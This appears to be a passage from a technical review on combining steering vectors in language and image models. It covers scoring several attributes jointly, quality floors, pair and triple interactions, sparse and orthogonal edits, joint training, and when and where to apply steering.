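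Activation transport comes closest to providing a common scale for strength. Its best strength was about 1 for reducing toxicity, adding concepts, making answers more truthful and changing the style of images. But applying two of its maps together at full strength almost never produced both concepts. Users therefore need to measure the combined effect as well as calibrate each direction separately.

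The main objection is that one setting may not suit all prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the same vector can have a strong effect on some prompts and no effect or the opposite effect on others. An average gain of 10 points could come from a gain of 30 on half the prompts and a loss of 10 on the rest. The effect can also change with the task. When Subbiah and colleagues switched from short questions to emails and summaries, the effects for headings and second-person narration became much weaker on both models, while the effect for tweet style became stronger.

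### Scoring all attributes together, with a quality floor

This also holds for text. Activation transport looks better than LinEAS when concepts are judged singly, but worse when they are counted jointly. Setting a minimum quality can also change which method is best. Orthogonalised vectors gave the highest trait score for pairs on Llama, 56.5, but their coherence was only 56.0. If the minimum coherence were 75, the best method would be the unit-length mean at layer 20, with a trait score of 49.2.

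To measure whether steering produces several attributes together, each reply has to be scored for all of them. Kang and colleagues instead average each measure over all replies before combining the measures, which can hide a failure. Suppose the replies were meant to be short and in German. If half were in German but long, and the other half were short but in English, both attributes would get partial credit although no reply had both.

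Minimum acceptable quality is harder to define for text than for images. Kang and colleagues present a short German reply about vaccines as a success, but it contains several grammatical mistakes. A fluent reply can also be factually wrong and still get a high coherence rating, so a test of several vectors needs to measure accuracy too.

### Testing triples as well as pairs

*Measured Sliders* found a decline from pairs to triples, and experiments with language models found a similar pattern. Subbiah and colleagues saw trait scores fall when they went from two vectors to three and four. Kang and colleagues found that results varied more for three attributes than for two.

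Neither team tested the stronger claim that some triples fail even though all three of their pairs work. Testing it would require running pairs and triples with the same prompts, vectors and strengths, then counting the failures that appear only in the triples. The text results support testing larger stacks, but no one has tested whether pairs could reveal most of the problems with less work.

Triples of steering vectors could behave differently in text. Because language models rescale their activations, a third vector can weaken the first two even when it is at right angles to both. This loss could be fairly predictable, and a user might correct it by raising all the strengths together. Interactions that depend on the particular concepts would be harder to correct.

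### Concepts that are not separable

Natural composition supports this lesson, but the evidence for added vectors is indirect. Lu and colleagues found more failures where representations overlap. Kang and colleagues found that the pair that combined better, language and refusal, was almost orthogonal, while language and conciseness had a slight positive overlap in late layers.

That comparison covers only two pairs, and the vectors did not act in those late layers. The weaker pair also has a simpler possible explanation. Kang and colleagues measure conciseness by counting tokens, and some languages take more tokens than English to say the same thing. If the reference replies were in English, a steered reply in such a language would score lower for conciseness even if neither vector affected the other.

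This lesson may not transfer between text and images, because separability means something different in each. Concepts that fail to combine in images, such as species and sex, may combine in text. Attributes that would occupy separate parts of a picture can also fail to combine in text, where they have to share the same sentences.

### Sparse and orthogonal edits

The evidence for sparse edits is positive but weak. LinEAS can penalise changes to activations so that many stay untouched, which raised the share of texts with both concepts from 16% to 19%. In a separate toxicity test on Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of the activations worked as well as changing all of them and did less harm to the model's general abilities. Sparse edits therefore seem to have few drawbacks, even if they do not solve the problem of combining concepts.

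Making vectors orthogonal gave no consistent benefit. It lowered the average trait score by 3.1 points on Qwen and raised it by 3.5 on Llama compared with adding the vectors at separate layers, and both differences are within measurement uncertainty. The comparison understates any effect, because the two methods are identical whenever a pair's tuned layers differ. Taken at face value, this result contradicts the advice to orthogonalise vectors after making them.

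Orthogonal vectors have been observed to combine well, but removing the overlap between two vectors may gain little if they are already nearly orthogonal. If their cosine is 0.1, for example, removing the overlap shortens the second vector by only 0.5%. Park and colleagues also object that ordinary angles are partly arbitrary, so vectors at right angles by the usual measure may still affect each other's concepts.

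### Training directions together

This lesson is unsettled. CompSlider reduced entanglement between image attributes by training them together on unusual combinations. LinEAS trains all the layers for one concept together but trains each concept separately. Its improvement over activation transport is therefore evidence for coordinating layers, but not for coordinating attributes.

Kang and colleagues describe two steering methods trained for combinations. One, by Nguyen and colleagues, learns when to apply each vector and penalises overlap between the vectors. The other, by Radevski and colleagues, learns special input tokens for combining behaviours. To isolate the value of joint training, a test would have to compare directions trained together with the same kind of directions trained separately, at matched strengths.

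Examples that combine several attributes are easier to get for text than for images. CompSlider had no pictures for many of its random combinations, whereas a developer can ask a language model to write examples that are, say, formal, cheerful and sceptical. The main argument against joint training, as with CompSlider, is the loss of flexibility, because users can now extract a vector from a few hundred examples and add it to any other vectors they have.

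### Delaying or localising the intervention

Starting to steer late protects an image's composition, but the evidence from text favors strong steering early. Scalena and colleagues' method, which sets steering strength automatically, usually applied the most steering during the first few tokens and then reduced it. This makes sense because a language model cannot revise its early words.

Steering only the first token was not enough either. In one example, a vector for Italian made the model begin its answer with "Due", Italian for "two", but the answer continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". A constant strength of 1 kept the whole answer in Italian, while a strength of 4 produced nonsense made of Italian words. For text, it seems better to start steering early and gradually reduce the strength, which is almost the opposite of a delayed slider.

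Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to apply each vector at a different layer. It helped van der Weij and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues used it successfully with layers 8 to 20 apart. Subbiah and colleagues, whose layers were at most four apart, got many incoherent replies. Vectors at separate layers are still not isolated from each other, because later layers receive activations that earlier vectors have already changed. The studies used different spacings, strengths and attributes, so it is impossible to tell how much the separation itself contributed.

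Steering only at certain positions in the text is more promising for attributes that belong in particular places. Rhyme and a question-and-answer structure were among the hardest traits to steer on both models, while a formal tone was among the easiest. Formality can affect every word in much the same way, but rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, which a vector applied equally to every token can't target.
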